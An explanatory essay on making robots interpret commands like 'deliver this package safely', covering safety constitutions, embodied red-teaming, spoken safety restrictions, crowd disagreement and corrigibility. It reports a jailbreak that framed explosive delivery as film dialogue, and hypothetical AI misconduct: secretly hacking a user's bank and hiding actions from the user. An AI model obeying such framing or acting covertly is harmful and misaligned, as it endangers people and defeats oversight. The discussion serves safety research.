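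The sender's revised command is a short list of rules, and a robot's makers can write a longer list that applies to every delivery. Sermanet and colleagues call this a *constitution*, a set of rules for safe behaviour, written in ordinary language, that goes at the start of a model's prompt. They had models write rules to prevent the undesirable situations they had generated, then combined the rules into constitutions of different lengths.

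With the best of these constitutions, a model's judgements matched people's 84.3% of the time on *ASIMOV*, more often than with a handwritten constitution or none. Amending one constitution automatically raised agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%. The amendments tended to make the rules more general, much like replacing "keep a metre from people on pavements" with "don't make people move into danger".

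Very short constitutions rely more on the underlying model having good intentions, while long, prescriptive ones held up better when the researchers used a compromised model. Sermanet and colleagues don't recommend one constitution for every robot, because laws and customs differ. They argue that plain-language rules are useful because people can read and change them. This helps in a feedback loop because a sender could point to the sentence that caused the trouble at the bakery.

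At 84.3% agreement, the model still differs from people on about one question in six. The questions are deliberately hard, so the robot wouldn't go wrong on one delivery in six, but the agreement rate is too low for a constitution to be the only protection.

Researchers from the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford made a broader version of this argument in *Science Robotics* in 2026. A chatbot can refuse to give bomb-making instructions no matter where the request comes from, but the same robot action can be fine or harmful depending on what is nearby. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), George Pappas, the senior author, gives the example that pouring hot water into a mug is fine, but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. The group recommends explicit constitutions, safety checks at several stages of the robot's software, and training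 data that includes safety information.

For the vase, a constitution might include the rule about adults. A separate check on the robot's speed would still work if the model misread that rule, and a model trained on safety data might recognise that the person at the door is too small to hold the vase. The three protections are independent only if they don't share a weakness. If they all rely on the same camera, for example, a dirty lens could make all three fail.

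Pappas and colleagues also raise the danger that the package itself may be harmful, which the sender's command doesn't address. In one experiment they cite, people persuaded a chatbot to have a robot deliver an explosive device by presenting the instructions as dialogue from a film. Interpreting "deliver this package safely" carefully includes considering what is in the package, which the sender may be the least likely person to disclose.

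### Changing the words

A robot that delivers safely when someone says "deliver this package safely" may not do so when someone says "drop this off, and be careful". Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, built an automatic way to look for this kind of failure:

1. GPT-4o looks at a picture of the robot's surroundings and a short description of a task, and writes ten instructions that a person might plausibly give. It does this five times, and the software keeps the most varied set.
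2. A simulated robot arm tries to follow each instruction.
3. The instructions that made the robot fail go back into the prompt as examples, and GPT-4o writes more like them.

Two robot-control models that succeeded about 90% of the time on a standard set of instructions did much worse on the new ones. Instructions found by testing one model also made the other fail. Some failures were unsafe, with robots dropping objects or colliding with things.

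The size of the drop is hard to interpret because some of the new instructions don't describe the same task. In the researchers' main example, a robot could follow "Close the drawer" but not "Grip the handle gently and pull it", which most people would take as a request to open the drawer. Another generated instruction tells the robot to turn a light off when the task was to turn it on, so a robot that obeyed it would be counted as failing. When a language model writes test instructions, a person should check that each one still means the same thing as the original.

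A team could collect twenty wordings of the command from people who haven't seen the tests, then try each one in the scenarios with the man with the walking stick, the bakery and the child at the door. The robot's passing distance and speed should barely change from one wording to another. If "be quick, but deliver it safely" makes the robot pass people faster, the team should decide whether a sender would want that. The hard limits should stay the same whatever the wording.

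### Adding a rule by voice during the delivery

However long the team tests, the robot will meet something that nobody planned for. Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, let a person add a restriction while the robot is moving, by saying something like "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". The method has four steps:

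1. The robot starts with a map of places it must not enter, such as walls.
2. Software works out a larger *unsafe set*, which contains every position and direction from which the robot could no longer avoid those places. A robot that needs a metre to stop is already in the unsafe set if it is half a metre from a wall and driving straight at it at full speed.
3. When the person speaks, a vision-language model finds the area in the camera image and draws a box around it. A depth sensor shows where the box lies on the floor, and the software adds that area to the map.
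4. The software updates the unsafe set. It starts from the previous version instead of from nothing, which saves time because most of the map hasn't changed.

The robot's ordinary planner controls the robot until it is about to enter the unsafe set. A *safety filter* then takes over and steers the robot away.

Santos and colleagues tested this in two simulated homes and on a small wheeled robot. Without the spoken restriction, the robot drove through the caution tape and reached its goal in about 18 seconds. With the restriction and the filter, it went around the tape and took 26 seconds. A version that passed the restriction to the planner but had no filter either hit obstacles or slowed down, found no other route, and drove over the rug it was supposed to avoid. The tests covered only a few scenes, so they don't show how often the method would fail in ordinary use.

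The wording made a large difference in one home. When the person said to avoid the "floormat and weights", the robot marked an area 0.83 times the true size. When they said "exercise station", it marked an area four times too large, covering most of the room. In the other home, every description of the rug gave roughly the right area. A vague warning therefore doesn't always cause trouble, but "keep away from the school" could close a whole street to the delivery robot, while "keep off the grass by the school gate" probably wouldn't.

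The warning also has to come early enough. Updating the unsafe set took about 3 seconds in one test, and when the person spoke too late, the robot entered the forbidden area before it could turn away. The filter then got it out as quickly as possible. The robot with the vase would travel 5 metres in 3 seconds, so a shout of "mind the puddle" from someone beside the puddle would come too late. A stop button is better for emergencies, and speech can be used for hazards further ahead.

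The filter can guarantee that the robot avoids the hazard only if the box around the hazard is accurate. If the vision-language model marks the wrong patch of pavement, the filter will keep the robot away from that patch instead. Santos and colleagues suggest calibrating the model's output, as KnowNo does for choices between actions.

Their method also never removes a forbidden area, so the site of a spill would stay off limits after someone had mopped it up. The robot should ask how long a new restriction lasts, and the team should review the spoken restrictions after each day's deliveries. If senders on different streets keep telling the robot to stay away from wet leaves, that rule belongs in the constitution. Other spoken rules, such as "don't give it to a child", don't concern an area on a map, so they have to go into the command itself. The robot should repeat the new wording to the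 sender before it sets off again.

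## When people share no understanding of the command

Feedback works best when the judges understand the command the same way, as most people would if they told a humanoid robot to jump. This can fail when people share an understanding that the robot lacks, when they disagree with each other, or when none of them has a settled idea of what the command means.

Each of these can leave a team with puzzling verdicts and a robot that doesn't improve. To tell them apart, the team can show each judge some of the same attempts twice, a few days apart and mixed in with others.

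| What is wrong | What the verdicts look like | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The robot lacks knowledge that people share | Judges agree with each other and with their own earlier verdicts, but the robot keeps getting it wrong | Find the missing knowledge and supply it |
| People disagree | Judges repeat their own verdicts but contradict each other | Decide whose verdict counts, and for what |
| Nobody has a settled idea | The same judge accepts an attempt one day and rejects it another day | Choose a meaning and tell people what it is |

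One command can involve all three problems. For "deliver this package safely", people agree that the robot must not run anyone over, but they disagree about how close it may pass. They have probably never thought about what it should do if a lost child starts following it.

### The robot lacks knowledge that people share

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems need to understand the world through the same concepts before they can share values. For example, young children think a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. So a child and an adult who both want to share juice fairly may still be unable to agree on what is fair.

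*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows how a gap in concepts can look like a difference in values. In its example, Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through an unlocked building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she prefers fast food.

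A calculation shows how wrong the observer can be. Suppose Alice makes the choice that fits her preference and her knowledge 95% of the time. On two trips the bakery is in the courtyard and she buys fast food. On a third trip the bakery is on an open street and she goes there. If she knows about the unlocked building, the chance of these three choices is:

- 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.002 if she prefers the bakery
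- 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 if she prefers fast food

An observer who started with no opinion would now be 95% sure that she prefers fast food. Now suppose the observer thinks there is a 50% chance that she doesn't know about the building. If she prefers the bakery and doesn't know, she would normally make all three choices, and the chance that she makes them all is 0.95³ = 0.857. Averaging this with 0.002 gives 0.430 for the bakery. The figure for fast food is still 0.045, so the observer is now about 90% sure that she prefers the bakery.

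Rane and colleagues tested this in simple grid mazes, where some walkers overlooked gaps in the obstacles. When a walker preferred a goal that could usually be reached only through the gaps, a program that inferred only preferences settled on the wrong one with high confidence, while a program that also inferred what the walker had noticed found the right one. They then showed the same paths to 100 people. In this hard case, 70% worked out the preference, compared with at least 98% in the three easier cases. The instructions had warned participants that some walkers might overlook the gaps, so people may do worse without that warning.

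The paper also sets a limit on how badly a robot can do if it ignores what the person believes:

loss ≤ γR / (1 − γ)² × m

Here R is the largest reward for a single step, m is the largest mismatch between how the world works and how the person thinks it works, and γ (between 0 and 1) sets how much future rewards count. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises γ / (1 − γ)² from 90 to 9,900, so a small misunderstanding can have a much larger effect when the robot plans far ahead. This is the worst case, and most misunderstandings will have a smaller effect.

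A delivery robot could make the same mistake. Suppose a sender guides it the long way round a park because they don't know that the gate is open. If the robot concludes that the sender dislikes the park, it may take the detour on every later delivery. It could instead ask whether the sender knows the gate is open.

The word "prerequisite" in the paper's title is probably too strong. The successful program learned the walker's concepts and preferences together, so neither had to come first. Feedback can also teach a concept. A judge who says "that's not a jump, its feet never left the floor" both rejects the attempt and explains the word.

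In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2024) argues that AI systems cannot reliably share people's values unless they can communicate in language. One argument is that misalignment often arises because one side knows something the other doesn't, as when a sender knows that a box contains a vase and the robot doesn't. The other is that a fixed objective function is too rigid, much like the hand-written rules of early AI. Language lets people describe a goal as precisely as they need to, and people with less common ground need more language to do so. LaCroix adds that the arguments make it plausible that language is very valuable, even if it isn't strictly necessary.

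LaCroix first posted the argument as *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), a few months before ChatGPT came out. Language models now give robots much of the ability LaCroix called for. Some of the failures that Rane and colleagues cite in 2024 come from older and narrower systems, such as an image classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Current models have been trained on a huge amount of text about wolves, juice and jumping. GPT-4o wrote usable reward functions for making a humanoid "jump like a real human" before anyone gave it feedback.

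But a robot also has to connect the words to what it sees and what its body can do. In the *ASIMOV-2.0* tests, the leading models of 2025 did well when they read about a danger, but much worse when they had to interpret video or account for the limits of a robot's body. Rane and colleagues expected progress to come from models that combine language with cameras and other sensors, and these results suggest that models still struggle to combine them.

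Collecting more yes-or-no verdicts is a slow way to close such a gap. Rane and colleagues point out that training on human feedback changes behaviour, but nobody knows exactly how it affects a model's concepts. It is quicker to have the robot predict the verdict on each attempt, and explain its prediction, before the judges respond. If nine out of ten judges reject a delivery that the robot predicted they would approve, its explanation will often show what it hasn't learned. For example, if the parcel was left in the rain, the explanation "the package arrived upright" suggests that the robot hasn't learned that rain can ruin a parcel.

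### People disagree

In 2017, two people watching a simulated blue robot disagreed about whether it was obeying the command "run". One voted no because the robot was only walking. Two seconds later, the other voted yes and explained, "thats how i run". The exchange appears in Mahoor, Felag and Bongard (2017), *Morphology dictates a robot's ability to ground crowd-proposed language*, which describes a larger version of the Twitch experiment on "jump".

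Suppose 20 judges watch a robot hop forward after the command "jump", and ten approve. All 20 may be unsure and answering at random. Or ten may be certain that a forward hop is a jump, while the other ten are certain that a jump has to go straight up. The approval rate is 50% in both cases, so the team can't tell from it whether the command is vague or has two clear but incompatible meanings.

Showing the attempt again separates the two. If a judge approves an attempt with probability p, the chance of getting the same verdict twice is

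p² + (1 − p)²

An unsure judge has p = 0.5, so the two verdicts match 50% of the time. A judge who is certain but makes a mistake one time in ten has p = 0.9 or p = 0.1, and the verdicts match 82% of the time.

With 20 judges, the team should therefore expect about 10 matching pairs if everyone is unsure and about 16 if there are two opposed groups. The team can reasonably conclude that the groups are real if at least 15 pairs match. Judges answering at random would reach 15 only 2% of the time, while opposed groups would reach it 86% of the time. Judges who remember their first answer will repeat it and look more certain than they are. It helps to wait a few days before asking again and to include plenty of other clips.

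If the judges turn out to be unsure, the attempt may be a borderline case. The team can check this by showing the judges some obvious jumps and obvious failures more than once. If the judges are consistent about those, they have a settled idea of jumping and this hop falls near its edge.

A learned reward model also hides the split. If half the judges always prefer a forward hop to a vertical one and the other half always prefer the vertical hop, the Bradley–Terry model gives both hops the same reward, just as it would if every judge were indifferent. If 60% prefer the forward hop and 40% the vertical one, the forward hop's reward is only 0.4 points higher. But a robot trained to maximize reward will hop forward every time, and the 40% will never see a jump they accept.

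Mahoor and colleagues note that the usual methods for learning one person's values don't cover groups whose members have different values. There are three obvious options.

*Separate versions for each user* work well when a choice affects only the person giving the command. One sender may want speed and another may not mind waiting, and the robot can serve both. Each version needs its own feedback, though, so a team might make one version for each large group and let new users choose. Separate versions don't work for how the robot behaves on a pavement, because that also affects passers-by, who haven't chosen a version.

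*Majority rule* produces one behaviour for everyone and needs no further discussion, but it ignores how strongly people feel. If 60% of passers-by don't mind a robot passing at 50 centimetres and 40% find it frightening, the robot is allowed to pass that close. The 40% may include most of the people who would step into the road to get away, like the man with the walking stick.

A majority can also fail to produce a winner. Suppose three judges rank three kinds of jump:

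| Judge | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Up | Forward | Repeated |
| Ben | Forward | Repeated | Up |
| Chloe | Repeated | Up | Forward |

Two of the three judges prefer a jump up over a jump forward, two prefer a jump forward over repeated jumps, and two prefer repeated jumps over a jump up. Whichever jump the robot makes, most of the judges would prefer a different one. More comparisons from these judges won't help, because each judge is already consistent.

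*A stated convention* is a rule that everyone can know, such as "the robot passes on the left at no more than 4 km/h". As with the rule about which side of the road to drive on, people don't have to think it is the best one, because much of its value comes from knowing what the robot will do. Someone still has to choose the convention, and the people it affects need a way to challenge it. Rane and colleagues make a similar point in *Concept Alignment* about human societies, which have a process for handling disagreements over values, through elections and courts, even though the results are imperfect.

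The vase's sender can decide how late it may arrive, and a citywide convention should cover passing distance and speed. A majority vote is good enough for something like the robot's doorbell tune. None of these methods should be able to remove a hard limit such as "never drive into anyone", since the person who gets hurt may have been outvoted.

Some datasets, such as *ASIMOV-2.0*, make this harder by leaving out the cases people disagree about. A team that leaves out such cases should keep them in a separate file, because they show where the team needs a convention.

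### Nobody has a settled idea

One of the robots in the 2017 experiment was a sphere with a pendulum inside. If someone tells it to jump, most of the checklist from the humanoid experiment doesn't apply, since a sphere has no knees to bend or legs to push off with. It might count as jumping if no part of it touches the floor, but the pendulum may not be able to lift it. Some people might accept a sudden lurch as a jump. People didn't already have either definition in mind, because few of them have ever thought about how a ball would jump.

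Mahoor and colleagues used ten kinds of robot, including a snake, a starfish, a crab, a table and several branching shapes. Over 31 days, 550 people gave the robots 516 different commands and more than 12,000 yes-or-no judgments.

The researchers define a robot as safe if it can accurately predict how people will judge an action before taking it. To show why, they describe a robot that breaks down a jammed door to fetch a book. Its engineers add a penalty for breaking doors. Then, when someone needs a life-saving medicine from behind a jammed door, the robot comes back without it. A robot that could predict people's reactions would recognize that they would accept a broken door for the medicine but not for the book. Mahoor and colleagues admit that prediction is not sufficient, because a robot could predict that people will object to an action and still take it.

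After the experiment, the researchers trained neural networks to make these predictions for each kind of robot. The networks received the position of the robot's head and the average movement of its joints at 100 moments, then predicted whether people had approved. There was enough data for only two commands, "move" and "stop". The researchers combined them by reversing the verdicts for "stop", so a robot rejected for moving when it should have stopped counted as a success at moving. Two of the simpler robots got too few approvals to be included, which left eight.

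For every robot except an ordinary four-legged one, seven of the eight in all, the networks predicted the real verdicts better than randomly shuffled ones. So people's reactions to the moving sphere followed some pattern, even though nobody had told them how a sphere should obey. Prediction errors were lowest for the starfish and the table, and both were significantly lower than the sphere's.

Nobody knows why the body made a difference. The starfish and the four-legged robot each had four legs, eight segments and eight motorised joints, so the number of parts can't explain it. Mahoor and colleagues suggest that viewers may have been more certain about some bodies because of how they moved or because one part hid another, but they didn't test this. They also say the errors were fairly high for every robot.

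There are two other reasons to be cautious. Each network learned from 200 movements that had all received unanimous verdicts, so the results don't show whether a robot could predict a disagreement like the one over "run". The robots also did not learn to obey more commands over the month. Robots that got better at one command probably died out when the crowd moved on to the next.

With the sphere, the ambiguity comes from the robot's body, but a command can also be ambiguous for any body. Matthews and Bongard (2020), in *Crowd grounding*, started their experiment with two commands, "moving" and "being interesting". They chose the second because it is unclear how anyone could write a formula for it. One difficulty is that being interesting depends on what the viewer has already seen. A somersault may be fascinating the first time and dull the twentieth, so a reward function based only on the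 somersault can't be right both times.

This experiment ran for more than nine months. Viewers saw two robots at once, with a question such as "Which is better at being interesting?", and typed the colour of the one they preferred. They could also add their own commands. More than 800 people gave verdicts, but only 1.2% of over two million showings received any. One person gave 3,963 verdicts, roughly an eighth of the total, while the typical participant gave six. A team that relies on volunteers should check how much of its data comes from one person.

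Matthews and Bongard wanted to know whether robots behaved similarly when given commands with similar meanings, such as "dance" and "dancing". They measured similarity of meaning with *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that a program assigns to words so that related words get similar lists. They measured similarity of behaviour with the crowd's feedback. If the robot that wins at "dance" usually also wins at "dancing", the two commands probably produce similar behaviour.

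Across all pairs of commands, they found no relationship between meaning and behaviour. Among commands with many verdicts, they found a weak one, with a correlation of at most 0.25. They suggest that people may have favoured robots that acted alike under similar commands, or may have proposed commands that encouraged this. But they also say the difference could be an artefact, because the measure is very noisy for commands with few verdicts. That seems the most likely explanation, since noise alone can hide a real relationship among rare commands and leave it visible among popular ones.

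The study gives little guidance on commands like "being interesting", for which Matthews and Bongard report no separate result. The five most popular commands were walking, jumping, running, clapping and rolling, all of which describe physical movements. Most robots were good at only a few commands. When the researchers examined the six largest families of robots separately, only one showed a link between meaning and behaviour.

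When people share no understanding of a command, a team can still make progress by showing them a wide range of attempts and asking what they would *like* the word to mean for this robot. People often work out their standards while judging, so the team should treat the first few rounds as exploration. It should then write down the answer, for example "for the ball, 'jump' means that it leaves the floor, and if it can't, it says so". Later users need to know that this was a choice, because the word alone won't make that obvious.

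### Why approved attempts can't settle every case

Even judges who agree with each other and with themselves can judge only a limited number of attempts, and any limited set of judgments fits more than one reward function, as the earlier staircase example showed. Philosophers call the general version of this problem the *rule-following problem*. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised it in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and Saul Kripke developed it in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

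Kripke's example is addition. He defines a rule called "quus" that gives the same answer as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, all their past sums fit both rules, and a sceptic can ask how they know that they meant "plus". Their past answers can't show which rule they meant, and if they remember telling themselves to "count the two piles together", the sceptic can ask what they meant by "count".

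A robot can be in the same position if people approve 50 jumps, all in rooms without a dog. Their verdicts fit both the rule "jump when told to" and the rule "jump when told to, but lie down if there is a dog". *Concept Alignment* takes a similar example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "part of a rabbit" or "rabbit at one moment in time".

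Suppose a team lists 20 situations, and a rule specifies whether the robot should jump in each one. There are 2²⁰ possible rules, just over a million. If judges settle 15 of the situations, 2⁵ = 32 rules remain. In each of the other five situations, 16 of these rules require the robot to jump and 16 require it not to. If all the rules were equally plausible, the 15 verdicts would therefore provide no evidence about the other five situations.

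People still arrive at the same rule because they find some rules more plausible than others. Nearly everyone who learns to add gives 125 for 68 + 57, and nobody has to rule out "quus". On Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, this agreement entitles people to say that someone means addition, since nothing in the person's own mind or history would settle it. A robot doesn't automatically share people's sense of which rules are natural, but a language model learns much of it from human writing, which is probably why robots that use one need so few examples.

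Rane and colleagues respond to Quine by arguing that people should judge mutual understanding by shared concepts instead of by how a system uses words. Researchers can look for those concepts inside a neural network, which can reveal that a robot has learned about snow instead of wolves. But they acknowledge that similar internal patterns don't guarantee that a model uses a concept as people do. Measurements of a network are finite, so they too will fit more than one concept.

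The team can eliminate many of the plausible rules by asking judges for their reasons and by testing situations where those rules lead to different actions, such as a room with a dog in it. But testing can't prove that the robot will apply the command as people would in every new case. Some untested situation will come up, so the team also needs a way to correct the robot after training ends.

Human feedback is also limited in the sphere example because people have no settled idea of how to apply the command. When people know how to apply a word, their judgment of a new case can be right or wrong. Here, their judgments set the rule, and another group could have set a different one without misunderstanding anything.

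### Doing what the user means, and checking

A machine can handle new cases by working out what its user probably means and checking with them before it does anything important. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, calls this "do what I mean and check" and set out the idea in May 2024 in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across most kinds of thinking.

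Herd compares such a system to a good employee. When asked to prepare reports for the first time, the employee repeats back which reports they will prepare, where they will get the information and when they will finish. When told to sell more of one product, they don't take customers from another of the company's products. Even if they are certain that their boss secretly wants a holiday, they ask before clearing the boss's calendar.

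The last example shows how this differs from learning a person's values. The system only needs to know what people usually mean by what they say, not what the user wants deep down. Herd estimated in 2024 that language models already got the usual meaning right more than 90% of the time. The system should also avoid plans that would make it harder for the user to give new instructions later. In an earlier post, *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI*, Herd argues that when it is unclear what people want and the consequences are important, asking them is simpler than inferring it from their behaviour.

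How often the system flags its own mistakes matters more than the 90% figure. If it misreads 10 commands in 100 but flags 8 of those as uncertain, checking leaves only 2 errors. If it flags none of them, all 10 errors remain. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, an older post about keeping AI systems under their users' control, makes this point about language. A listener with a shallow understanding often can't tell that a sentence is ambiguous, and so takes it too literally.

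In one example from the post's discussion, someone asks an AI to make some money, and it secretly hacks into their bank because it doesn't know that they would object. One reply calls this a failure of competence that a capable system should easily avoid. On this view, it would be much worse if the system hid its actions because it expected the user to stop it. The distinction is useful because people can still correct a system that makes honest mistakes and doesn't hide them. This is less reassuring when the system controls a robot, since its first mistake may hurt someone before anyone can correct it.

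A deeper objection is that a command may involve something the user has never considered, so there is no intended meaning to work out. Suppose the delivery robot discovers that its motor makes a high-pitched noise that distresses guide dogs. The sender meant neither "avoid guide dogs" nor "ignore guide dogs". Asking what they would have meant if they had thought about it doesn't settle the matter, because the answer could depend on how long they thought and what they learned while thinking. Telling the robot to "do what I mean" doesn't help either, because the robot has to interpret that command too.

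The best reply is that the robot can ask the sender to choose instead of searching for a hidden meaning. It can say, "My motor seems to upset guide dogs, and the quieter route takes ten minutes longer. Which route should I take?" The sender then makes a decision they hadn't made when they gave the command. Herd's argument relies on such exchanges continuing as the system becomes more capable, so that people can work out what they want as they go, and can shut the system down and change it if they don't like its answers. This only works if progress is slow enough for people to keep up.

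The reply works only if the robot recognises that the noise is worth mentioning. It will notice thousands of things that the sender has never considered, such as the colour of every front door, and it can't ask about all of them. To pick out the guide dogs, it already needs a fairly good idea of what people care about, so the problem of missing concepts returns. Herd has since written in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* that the approach now looks harder than before but also more likely to be what developers try.

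Checking with the user also doesn't settle disagreements between the user and everyone else. The sender may say that saving ten minutes matters more than the dogs, and a robot that only does what its user means will take the noisy route. The dogs' owners never gave the robot a command, so a convention or a law has to protect their interests.
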